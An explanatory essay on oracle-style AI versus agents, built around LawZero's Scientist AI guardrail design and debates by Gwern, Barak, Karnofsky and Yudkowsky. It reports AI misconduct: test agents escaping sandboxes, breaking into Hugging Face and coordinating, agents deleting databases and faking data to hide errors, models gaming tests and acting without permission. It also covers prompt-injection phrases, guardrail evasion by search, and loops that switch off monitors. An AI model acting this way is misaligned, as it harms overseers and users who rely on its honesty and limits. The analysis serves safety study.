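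Although training ignores the consequences of forecasts, the predictor can still answer a question such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 99 percent?", because it treats the printed forecast as an event like any other. When forecasts of 5 and 99 percent would both come true if printed, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between them by following a written rule such as "prefer the forecast with less predicted harm". Under that rule, the newspaper would print 5 percent. The rule does give the system a preference for solvent banks, but it is written in code that an auditor can read.

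### The scaffold and the guardrail

The paper calls this surrounding code the scaffold. The scaffold can search the web, query databases, run programs and ask the predictor a series of questions. Whatever it finds is rewritten in the same way as the training data before it reaches the predictor. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the predictor therefore receives only the fact that somebody wrote those words. If part of the system learns which tools to use, its success must be measured by whether the estimate becomes more accurate, never by a result in the outside world.

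The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer, and for this it uses the predictor as a guardrail:

1. The predictor estimates the answer to the user's question.
2. It then estimates the probability of a harm that the designers have named in advance, first supposing that the scaffold releases the answer and then supposing that it withholds it.
3. The scaffold compares the two probabilities on a scale called log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which makes a change from one in a million to one in a thousand count as a large one.
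4. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a set threshold or more, the user receives only a "no prediction" symbol.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure leads to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1 percent, releasing the figure multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, so the scaffold withholds it.

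The symbol can also reveal information. If the system tells a user that ninety recipes won't work and returns the symbol for the ninety-first, he may guess that the ninety-first works. Designers would probably have to make the system refuse whole topics, including questions with harmless answers.

### The main theorem

Even if the training target is honest, a particular training run could by bad luck produce a predictor that does harm. The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the chance of this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the named harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers anything. At every step of training,

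probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers pick predictors by random initialisation, before any training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

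The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes coordinated dishonesty. Because the guardrail blocks any answer with a high estimate of harm, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm at every point where an honest estimate would stop the plan. Random mistakes don't achieve this, since some overestimate harm and others have nothing to do with the plan. In the paper's example, a predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 harmful replies to each, and the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 as safe. If each misjudgement had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of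 making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

The argument for a small C is consequence invariance. Training rewards predictors for matching the data and never for causing harm, so it doesn't favour the dangerous predictors in a band because they are dangerous. It could still favour them by accident, if some feature that helps in training were correlated with being dangerous.

Several further conditions give the theorem its practical meaning:

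- Training must aim at a single best answer to every question, the honest posterior.
- Nobody may have slanted the data or the starting assumptions in order to produce a harmful result.
- A perfectly honest predictor behind the same guardrail must itself be safe enough.

Checking answers individually doesn't guarantee the last condition. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, well under the threshold. If the increases add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which increases a one-in-a-million risk to about 2 percent.

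The paper also excludes harms from people misusing an honest predictor, from honest mistakes due to missing data, and from interactions between several predictors. It assesses danger by what the honest posterior would expect, so it doesn't count hazards with no sign in the data. And it covers only harms that need many mistakes or very large ones. A single wrong answer that reveals the last missing step of a weapon design may not be covered.

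### Whether a real network meets the conditions

The chatbot calculation holds only if errors are independent. The paper says that its 1 in 100 figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A trained network's errors are often far from independent, because it applies the same pattern to similar cases. A network that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless would approve flattering replies to all 100 users. If 1 network in 100 learns this, the chance of all 10,000 misjudgements is also about 1 in 100.

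According to the paper, a mistake of this sort must still be rare among predictors with the same training error, and nothing in training favours it. An appendix adds that such mistakes can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can change a great deal with little effect on its training error. A mistaken belief about flattery might be such a case, since it affects very few of the questions in a huge set of training data. The design tries to prevent this by giving questions about harm a minimum weight in training, which helps with the harms its designers thought of.

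C and R are also very hard to measure, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice. It proposes training many networks from different random starts, grouping those with similar training error, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. Finding none would prove little, because a sample of 1,000 networks without a dangerous one shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the dangerous share is below about 0.3 percent, a limit far above one in a billion.

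The argument for accuracy has a similar gap. It assumes that the network approaches the honest posterior as training continues, but it includes no estimate of how quickly. A finite network could be close to the posterior on ordinary questions but far from it on unusual ones, where a guardrail matters most. For this reason, the paper recommends wide safety margins and frequent refusals to answer.

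Experiments could settle some of this, but the 2026 paper reports none. It lists requirements for rewriting raw text into facts and communication acts, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It also leaves the most basic tests to future work, including whether the predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X" and whether its confidence is justified. LawZero also says some assumptions would benefit from testing.

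The theorem applies least to the version that is easiest to build, an adapted language model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to start by adapting an existing language model into a guardrail, and to train a predictor from scratch later. The 2026 design rules out starting from a language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. The share of dangerous predictors could be far higher among those that start from a language model than among those that start from random networks. Experiments with an adapted model could show that the method makes answers more honest, as the paper suggests, but they would provide little evidence about R.

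### Whether the search for hypotheses could become goal-directed

A possibility such as the fungus has to be proposed before the predictor can give it a probability. In the 2026 design, a learned component called the Explainer proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. The predictor then estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over the results. LawZero describes this as a neutral estimator checking the output of a generator.

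The Explainer is the part that looks most like an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggested building its search on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. The reward would be for good explanations, not for results in the world, but the Explainer still makes choices and learns which ones are rewarded.

The Explainer's choice of theories affects the answer even if the probabilities themselves are unbiased. In the greenhouse example, if the Explainer never mentions the fungus, the other two theories share all the weight, at 75 and 25 percent, and the estimated chance of recovery rises from 37 to 78 percent. An Explainer that regularly left out dangerous possibilities could lead a guardrail to approve almost anything.

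The design has some defences. The Explainer must include the truth of any claim that the question mentions. Its explanations are in plain language, so an auditor can read them, and training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. The network can also answer directly, without the Explainer, and a large difference between the two answers would be a warning sign. But an auditor who reads a plausible list of theories may not notice that one is missing.

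A related worry is that a goal could form inside the predictor. The paper accepts that a network might contain an internal process that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It argues that such a process would either show up in the explanations or have to produce the coordinated errors that the theorem implies are unlikely. The strength of this argument depends on the case for C and R being small.

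In the forum discussion where Bengio and colleagues presented the 2025 proposal, one commenter thought that a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself, and that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply what it had learned to its own situation. A respondent who did not claim to speak for Bengio pointed to how the system is trained. The respondent argued that a system rewarded for a company's share price over several years would almost certainly become a powerful agent. Today's language models are less likely to, because they are rewarded for shorter tasks, and so is a predictor trained on its answers alone, because it gets no reward for results. The commenter agreed about the direction but doubted that the protections would hold if the system became superhuman.

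Another participant raised a drawback that this comparison leaves out. Agency is useful, so a system without it may need more computing power to reach a given ability, such as finding a cure for a cancer. If more computing power also makes hidden agency more likely, some of the benefit of leaving agency out is lost. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

### Answers that nobody can check

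People can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but they can't easily check a superhuman system's view on whether a new AI design is safe, where honesty matters more. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has actually worked out when its trainers can verify only some of its answers. The 2026 paper claims to solve only part of it. The system has to state the reasons for its answers, and those reasons have to be consistent with each other, but it may never reveal knowledge that it can't put into words.

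The paper's proposed tests mostly check for consistency. A tester could ask whether a compound is toxic and, separately, whether a chemist would say it is, and see whether the answers differ where they should. She could also rephrase the question, translate it, or ask about the opposite claim. These tests would expose a predictor that only repeats what people say, since its two answers about the compound would always agree.

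They would not expose a predictor that was consistently wrong. The forum commenter noted that several models of the world might fit all the data and each give a complete set of consistent answers. A very capable system might be able to choose between them without humans being able to tell. In theory, an honest predictor cannot choose, because it must average over all the models in proportion to their probability. But if the data contain little about a question, training provides little evidence for correcting a predictor that departs from this average.

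Contested moral questions are harder still. The predictor can learn that many people call an action cruel, but the paper offers no guarantee that it will learn whether the action is wrong. Designers must therefore describe the harms that the guardrail looks for. The paper acknowledges that a description robust enough to withstand determined attempts to evade it would arguably solve AI alignment by itself. The design can work with a less robust description because training never rewards the predictor for avoiding or causing the described harm.

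### A guardrail on an agent

An agent whose actions must pass a guardrail is still an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that a system can be agentic even if its predictor is not, and that the theorem doesn't cover agents built this way.

It is harder for a guardrail to handle an agent than a grower's question, because the agent may search for an action that the guardrail will approve. If the predictor wrongly approves 1 harmful action in 1,000, an agent that tries 5,000 harmful variations will get about 5 through. An agent that learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts. The theorem covers errors that training happens to leave in the predictor, but not an opponent's search for those errors. The paper lists adversarial questions among the problems outside its scope.

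Refusal is also a less reliable safeguard for an agent than for an oracle. Usually nothing happens when an oracle withholds an answer, but if a guardrail blocks an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, the records may be left in a worse state than if the agent had continued. The paper therefore calls for a safe fallback action in such cases, which someone has to design for each task.

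The forum participants disagreed about whether an oracle whose advice people follow differs from an agent. One pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone makes the moves it rates highest. Another replied that an agent picks its outputs for their effects, so it will change them if people plan to respond differently. An honest oracle gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, except when its prediction is self-fulfilling. The next participant asked about someone who gets the code for a robot from an oracle and installs it unread. Even if the oracle told the truth about which code would work, the robot will act on whatever goal its owner put in the question.

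## Which dangers remain when an AI only answers

Most of an oracle's answers affect the world only after someone reads them, decides whether to believe them and acts on them. This can cause harm if the reader wants to hurt someone, if the answer misleads them, or if they carry out a plan without understanding it. An answer can also take effect without anyone reading it, as when a person installs the oracle's code on a robot or a program executes whatever the oracle suggests.

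Oracle training and limits on deployment could make these steps safer. Oracle training rewards a model only for accuracy on fixed data, as in the Scientist AI design. Limits on deployment restrict what people can do with a finished model, for example by withholding tools, capping the length of answers or checking who the users are.

### Harms that need the ability to act

Several incidents in 2026 show what an oracle would rule out. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems, and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated independently and counted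 about 1,200 agents involved, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep separate (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. Many agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

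*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access and that their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 outside systems.

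The models could do this only because they could run commands and see the results. A model whose text goes only to a human reader might describe the same attack, but a person would have to carry it out. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes some smaller accidents that also depended on the ability to act. A coding agent deleted the software firm PocketOS's entire production database and its backups, and in 2025 an assistant from the software platform Replit wiped a company database during a freeze on changes. The Replit assistant then generated fake data that covered up its errors. An oracle could still have given a false report about the database, even though it could not have deleted it.

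The protection is weaker for an oracle that can look things up. The software around a Scientist AI may search the web and run programs to improve an estimate, which gives it a small ability to act. OpenAI's models were also supposed to have only the access their tasks required.

### Why the agents misbehaved

Taking away the tools prevents the break-ins, but it may leave in place whatever made the models attempt them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) traces the behaviour to how companies train their most capable models. He blames imitation of people and training on human ratings, both of which the Scientist AI design avoids, as well as rewards for correct answers and completed tasks. After training, the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming.

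On this account, agents with overlapping goals benefit from communicating. A larger model trained for longer finds better ways to reach its goals, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to worsen unless developers change how they train models. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of his post, reports that he links the cheating to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can become unreliable once people make it a target.

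OpenAI's own account partly supports this, listing cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that training reinforced them. But it also blames missing safeguards. In a test it built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

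Anthropic explains its own incidents differently, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The models had been told to attack and falsely assured that the targets weren't real, and Anthropic found no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. This explains most of what happened, but it fits the oldest of the three models less well. In all four of its runs, that model eventually recognised that the system was real but never stopped for that reason, whereas the newest model did stop when it reached the same conclusion.

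Configuration mistakes are also unlikely to explain the wider pattern. An opinion piece in Newsday cites a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that every new model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. Nobody has isolated the cause. The Decoder reported that METR has asked for access that would let outsiders reproduce such incidents, and for experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

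Removing a model's tools deals with most of the problem if Anthropic's explanation is right, but if Bengio's is right, a model trained as an agent keeps its tendencies and can still express them in text. Even a short text can prompt another agent to act. On OpenAI's message board, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

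### Truthful answers to people who want to do harm

Oracle training does nothing to prevent misuse. A correct answer to a question about a lock helps a burglar as well as a locksmith, and a more accurate oracle helps the burglar more. The safety theorem for the Scientist AI explicitly excludes misuse.

The most serious cases concern weapons. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, discussed in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, warns that the threat of new biological weapons grows as AI gets better at science. Knowledge is a large part of that threat, and an oracle supplies it. The report also describes the growing use of AI in real cyberattacks. Bengio cites a campaign in late 2025 in which a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent. With only an oracle, the group would have had to carry out each step itself, which would have made the campaign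 slower and more expensive but not impossible.

Developers can reduce the danger by refusing certain topics, putting guardrails on the answers or checking who is asking. But a filter that sees only the question has trouble telling a burglar from a locksmith. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about locks is a burglar, and a filter blocks 99 percent of burglars and 1 percent of everyone else. Out of a million people, it blocks 99 burglars, lets one through and refuses 9,999 honest people. Society can tolerate one more burglar but may not be able to tolerate one more person who knows how to make a pathogen. For the most dangerous topics, developers probably have to refuse everyone except users whose identity and work they have checked.

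Neither honest training nor a filter under the owner's control would stop an oracle's owner from using it to gain power. In the same interview, Bengio worries that AI could help companies create or preserve monopolies and help politicians strengthen their hold on power against their opponents. An oracle could provide much of this help by answering questions about which rival to buy or which districts to redraw.

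### Answers that persuade

An oracle's answer can also change what its reader wants to do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models can do this with text alone. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, an AI or a human argued for one side of a policy issue. The human persuaders were ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts had time to prepare and competed for cash bonuses.

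The debaters moved people 8.3 percentage points towards their side, compared with a control group. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters, or 6.0 points further counting only the first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the gap to 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the side they heard, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

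The fourth experiment used real money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Rewarding a system for persuading people would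 therefore do little to make it accurate.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. This drop is more reassuring about elections that are months away than about decisions people make within minutes, such as whether to donate, sell shares or give an AI more access.

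The experiments show how well a model can persuade when instructed to, but not whether it would try to persuade unprompted. Models' flattery of users suggests that some persuasion does arise unprompted. Oracle training removes the reward for pleasing human raters, and an answer that is a single probability leaves little room for rhetoric. A published probability can still become a self-fulfilling prediction, however.

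Oracle training does not stop people from using an honest oracle to persuade others. A fundraiser could write fifty versions of a letter, ask the oracle how likely a typical reader is to donate after reading each one, and send the version with the highest probability. Every answer would be true, and the donors would never know an oracle was involved.

The experiment with the slower AI suggests that capping the length and speed of an oracle's answers would make it less persuasive, but only down to about the level of a good debater. The caps would also rule out the long explanations that make an oracle useful for studying a contract or a medical diagnosis.

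### Plans that nobody fully understands

An honest answer to a well-meaning reader can still do harm if the reader can't judge it. This was the main issue in the 2012 exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky's case for tool AI started from Google Maps, which plans routes far better than any person but has no goal of getting anyone to drive them. The driver can ask for another route or ignore the one shown. Karnofsky argued that a much more capable AI could likewise calculate which action best served some purpose, then explain the action and its likely consequences to a person, who would decide what to do. He criticised the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting this possibility.

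In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, Karnofsky had described such a tool as a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a formula for scoring outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action.
3. Score each predicted outcome.
4. Report the action with the highest score.

Yudkowsky replied that stopping an AI from carrying out its plans removes less of the danger than it seems to. Travel time is a good score for a driving route because drivers mostly want to arrive soon, and anyone can see whether a route makes sense. But a formula for scoring plans to cure a disease has to include everything people care about, because the best-scoring plan may sacrifice whatever the formula leaves out. People also can't inspect every consequence of a plan that is beyond their understanding, so the tool has to select which ones to show them. Selecting well requires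 knowledge of what matters to people, and giving an AI that knowledge was one of the hard problems Karnofsky's proposal was supposed to avoid.

Suppose a town asks a tool for the cheapest way to secure its water supply, and the tool finds 1,000 workable plans. Of these, 990 cost between $80 million and $120 million. The other ten cost between $60 million and $100 million because they drain the groundwater under a neighbouring valley, and the tool's cost formula doesn't include that harm. If the costs are spread evenly and independently over each range, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of the ten costs less than $80 million, which makes it cheaper than every harmless plan. The tool will therefore almost certainly recommend draining the valley's groundwater, even though only 1 plan in 100 does so. Every statement in its report could still be true.

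Karnofsky was right that a program can be very good at planning without carrying out its plans. For several years, people used chat models in much this way, to draft plans and code that they then checked themselves. The town's engineers could also reject the plan, which they couldn't do if an agent had already started pumping. But Yudkowsky was right that being able to reject a plan helps little if you can't tell what is wrong with it.

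Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to a tool that searches for the highest-scoring plan. A predictor that only estimates probabilities doesn't need a formula for everything people value. The town could ask it how likely the valley's wells are to run dry within twenty years under the recommended plan, and an honest predictor would give a high probability. Oracle training reduces this danger, but only for side effects that somebody thinks to ask about. The town could also limit itself to plans that its engineers can understand, or build in stages and measure the groundwater after each one, but it would then lose some of the plans that people most need a very capable AI to find.

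Neither man's argument dealt with how developers would build these systems. Karnofsky's program is one that a person writes line by line, but developers train today's models and can't simply specify how they will behave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes produced a test's expected results without solving the problem, although neither its users nor its engineers wanted it to cheat. This argument gives more reason to distrust a tool that was trained like an agent than a predictor that was never rewarded for completing a task.

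### A program that turns an oracle into an agent

Karnofsky's short program becomes an agent if its last step carries out the best action instead of reporting it. Tallinn asked him at the time whether such an extension would be rather trivial. With a language model, a programmer can make this extension without changing the model, as today's agent products show. A program sends the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and the question "What next?", carries out the answer, adds the result to the record and repeats the process.

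A predictor that gives only probabilities can fill the same role if another program lists possible next steps for it to rate. A 50-step task with 20 options at each step takes 1,000 questions, or about 17 minutes at one second per question. Restricting answers to probabilities therefore slows the loop but doesn't prevent it.

The resulting agent can behave dangerously even if every answer is honest. Suppose a firm uses such a loop to move its customer records to a new system overnight, and a monitor pauses the work whenever something looks odd. The predictor estimates a 90 percent chance of finishing by morning if the monitor stays on, and a 94 percent chance if the program first turns it off. Both estimates are honest and the predictor has no goal, but the program turns off the monitor because the firm gave it a goal and a rule to choose whatever makes success most likely.

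Training an AI as an oracle therefore doesn't prevent someone from turning it into an agent, and a more accurate oracle makes a more capable agent. Honest predictions would still help a careful programmer, who could have the loop query the oracle about whether each step weakens human oversight and reject any step that does. But a careless programmer can leave out this guardrail. An existing agent can also query an oracle to get better plans than it could make itself.

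A developer can limit how people use an oracle only while it controls the model. A company that runs an oracle on its own computers can cap the number of questions per user and look for signs of automation, although a program that asks slowly may look like a busy person. Anyone who has a copy of the model can write a program that repeatedly questions it and acts on the answers, without the company finding out.

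The oracle might also recommend that it be turned into an agent. Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that this could happen even if the oracle has no hidden goal. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan is then likely to use the tool as an agent, and the more capable the tool is, the better that plan becomes. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could involve copying the tool's software into another system, or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its recommendations.

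One commenter on the post argued that a tool told to do a particular thing and stop would not produce an agent that carries on. Someone replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not restrict what the plan contains. Another commenter thought that the argument applies only to a system that can reason about changes to itself. A third objected that developers will probably build future tools on earlier ones that never turned into agents, so they would have some warning. A defender of the argument said that it clearly works in a toy example, but conceded that how far it extends to real systems is a much longer question.

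Armstrong's argument needs a system that searches for the best plan. A predictor that answers only the question put to it would never suggest running a project itself, but if a manager asked whether the project would finish sooner with the AI running the work directly, the true answer would often be yes. This advantage would remain even though oracle training would stop the system from hiding or exaggerating it.

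People may also turn an oracle into an agent gradually. One commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. The owner of the furniture workshop could end up with an agent without ever deciding to buy one. She might first let a program copy the oracle's draft orders into emails for her to send. After a month without mistakes, she might let it send orders under $100 by itself, and a year later raise the limit to $5,000.

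The table assumes that the training works as intended.

| Danger | Limits on deployment | Oracle training |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself breaks into systems or damages them | Removed while it has no tools | Reduced if someone later gives it tools |
| Someone uses a truthful answer to do harm | Reduced for outside users, unchanged for the owner | Unchanged |
| The AI manipulates its reader | Reduced by short, slow answers | Reduced |
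| Someone uses the AI to persuade other people | Reduced | Unchanged |
| People carry out a plan without seeing its side effects | Reduced if they accept only plans they can follow | Reduced for side effects they ask about |
| A program carries out the answers and asks for more | Reduced while the developer controls every copy | Unchanged |

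## What an AI loses in ability when it cannot act

An AI that cannot act may also reason less well, if intelligence depends partly on the freedom to try things. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents get more done because they don't wait for people, and that choosing their own actions also makes them better at learning and reasoning. On this argument, people who insist on tool AIs would fall behind in intelligence as well as speed.

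### Waiting for a person to approve

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As one step of a process gets faster, the steps that stay slow take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a firm needs nine hours to analyse a possible purchase and one hour for a manager to review the analysis. Dropping the review would save a tenth of the time. If an oracle cuts the analysis to nine minutes, the whole process takes 69 minutes and dropping the review would save 60 of them, so the firm has a stronger reason to drop it.

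If people account for a share h of the original time a process takes, improving the AI can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a high-speed trading program in which a person causes half of the delay, so improving the program can at most double the speed of trading.

People who review an AI's suggestions can also stop improving the result. In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing and the person picked among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. But chess has a score that everyone accepts, so it is easy to see when the person no longer helps. A manager who reviews a purchase may know something about the firm's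 aims that nobody wrote into the program, and that knowledge stays useful even when the program's analysis is excellent.

Another of Gwern's examples is YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting which one a user would watch next. It switched to reinforcement learning, which also took account of what each recommendation led to later. The lead author of that work called it the largest single launch improvement at YouTube for two years, and said that the site could now lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar videos. This was a real gain in ability, but it was the ability to change users, which advocates of oracles want to give up.

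### Choosing what to compute, what to learn from and what to try

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to answer, in which case it does as well as a tool, and it does better when other actions help. The proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by experimenting. An agent trained on a limited budget may not meet these conditions. The proof also doesn't show how large the advantage is, so most of Gwern's essay is about where an advantage could come from.

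One source of an agent's advantage is that it can choose which computations to run. A translation program does better if it can go back to the words that matter for the next phrase than if it weights every word equally. A system can also choose how long to work. Suppose it has 590 seconds for 100 questions, of which 90 need one second each and ten need 50. If it divides the time equally, it spends 5.9 seconds on each question and fails the ten hard ones. If it can decide when to move on, it has just enough time for all of them. Designers have to penalize such a system for each extra step, since otherwise it would spend as long as possible on everything.

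A system can also choose which data to learn from, which researchers call active learning. Suppose a pottery has fired 1,000 tiles, each one degree hotter than the last, and wants to know at what temperature the glaze starts to crack. An inspector who picks tiles at random has to examine about 667 on average before she has seen the last sound tile and the first cracked one. If she starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, she needs ten. Gwern cites theoretical results of the same kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error of at most ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly the logarithm of 1/ε. Real problems rarely divide so neatly. (Programs can likewise search for a good network design, or for settings such as how strongly the network adjusts to each error, which engineers would otherwise pick by hand.)

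The last kind of choice is which experiment to try. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself and became superhuman, partly by exploring positions that were not in the records. A network that has learned only from records can even respond poorly to a very bad move, because no human player in the records made one. Gwern's other example is a robot arm learning to grip. Random arm movements would probably not include a successful grip, so a system limited to them would have nothing to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how it fails and try again.

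Not all of these examples count against oracles, since only the robot arm has to move something. A program that decides which words to attend to, picks the next tile to inspect in a set of stored records, or plays Go against itself has no effect outside the computer. An oracle could do all of this and still affect the world only through its answers. Gwern is criticising a stricter kind of tool, one that learns from fixed data and makes no choices of its own. An oracle that is free to choose its calculations loses intelligence only where a system has to learn by acting on the world because no record or simulation will do.

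Gwern concedes that systems with this freedom are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. The essay also quotes Bostrom's warning that a program clever enough to plan its own search might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it.

### Prediction as the heavy lifting

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that Gwern is wrong about where an AI's intelligence lies. His post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) starts from the idea that more computing power brings more intelligence, however one defines intelligence. He estimates that a model such as GPT-3.5 used 99.9 percent of its computing power to learn to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection, and the rest to become a useful chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift and the chatbot training to a light adapter fitted to it. An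 agent that trades shares would be the same forklift with a different adapter.

Barak argues that tools and agents are specialised for different jobs. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that companies will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. A model trained on text can learn from every word, whereas an agent has to act and wait for a reward. If each step in the 3.6-trillion-step training run he mentions meant taking an action and waiting one second for the result, the run would take about 114,000 years. A million copies practising in parallel in a simulation could finish it in six weeks, but waiting is a decisive obstacle for anything that has to happen in a laboratory or an office.

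If Barak is right, a developer who refuses to build agents keeps nearly all of the intelligence. But his estimate measures the resources each stage of training uses, which is a poor guide to what the stage contributes. A stage that uses few resources can still be essential. Prediction also involves more agency than the image of a forklift suggests. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text. The designers of the Scientist AI rewrite their training data because of this same imitation.

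### Models that learn how to think before they answer

Both arguments predate the reasoning models that developers began to release in 2024. Such a model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. While answering, it may try a method, abandon it, check a calculation and decide that it has done enough. These are the inner actions that Gwern described, and the models learn them through reinforcement learning, as Gwern expected. Yet a reasoning model in a chat window without tools is still an oracle, at least in how its owner deploys it. A system that can only reply has therefore turned out to get much of the benefit of choosing actions.

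Barak's picture now seems less accurate, although a reasoning model does start out as a predictor of text. Later training changes which problems the model can solve, which seems like more than an adapter would do. The supply of good training text is also limited. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that developers may get past a data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. If progress comes to depend on interaction with the real world, oracles will lose more by being unable to act.

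Reasoning training has both advantages and drawbacks for safety. When the reward depends only on matching a known answer to a mathematics problem, the model's effects on the world cannot change it, so this training can respect consequence invariance in the plain sense. But a model can also earn the reward by fooling the grader, and the training gives it long practice in working towards a result. Bengio named rewards for correct answers among the causes of agents' misbehaviour in 2026. A developer who wants an oracle as capable as today's reasoning models may have to use this kind of training despite these risks.

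### What a test with and without tools measures

One way to measure the loss is to test a model on the same questions with and without tools such as web search and a program for running code. Suppose it gets 65 percent right with tools and 50 percent without them. That 15-point difference may not be the amount an oracle would lose.

Part of the gap, however, is unrelated to agency. Web searches and calculations only bring in information, and the software around a Scientist AI may use both. If the questions have been public for a while, a search may also find the answers. An oracle with these tools might therefore lose much less than 15 points.

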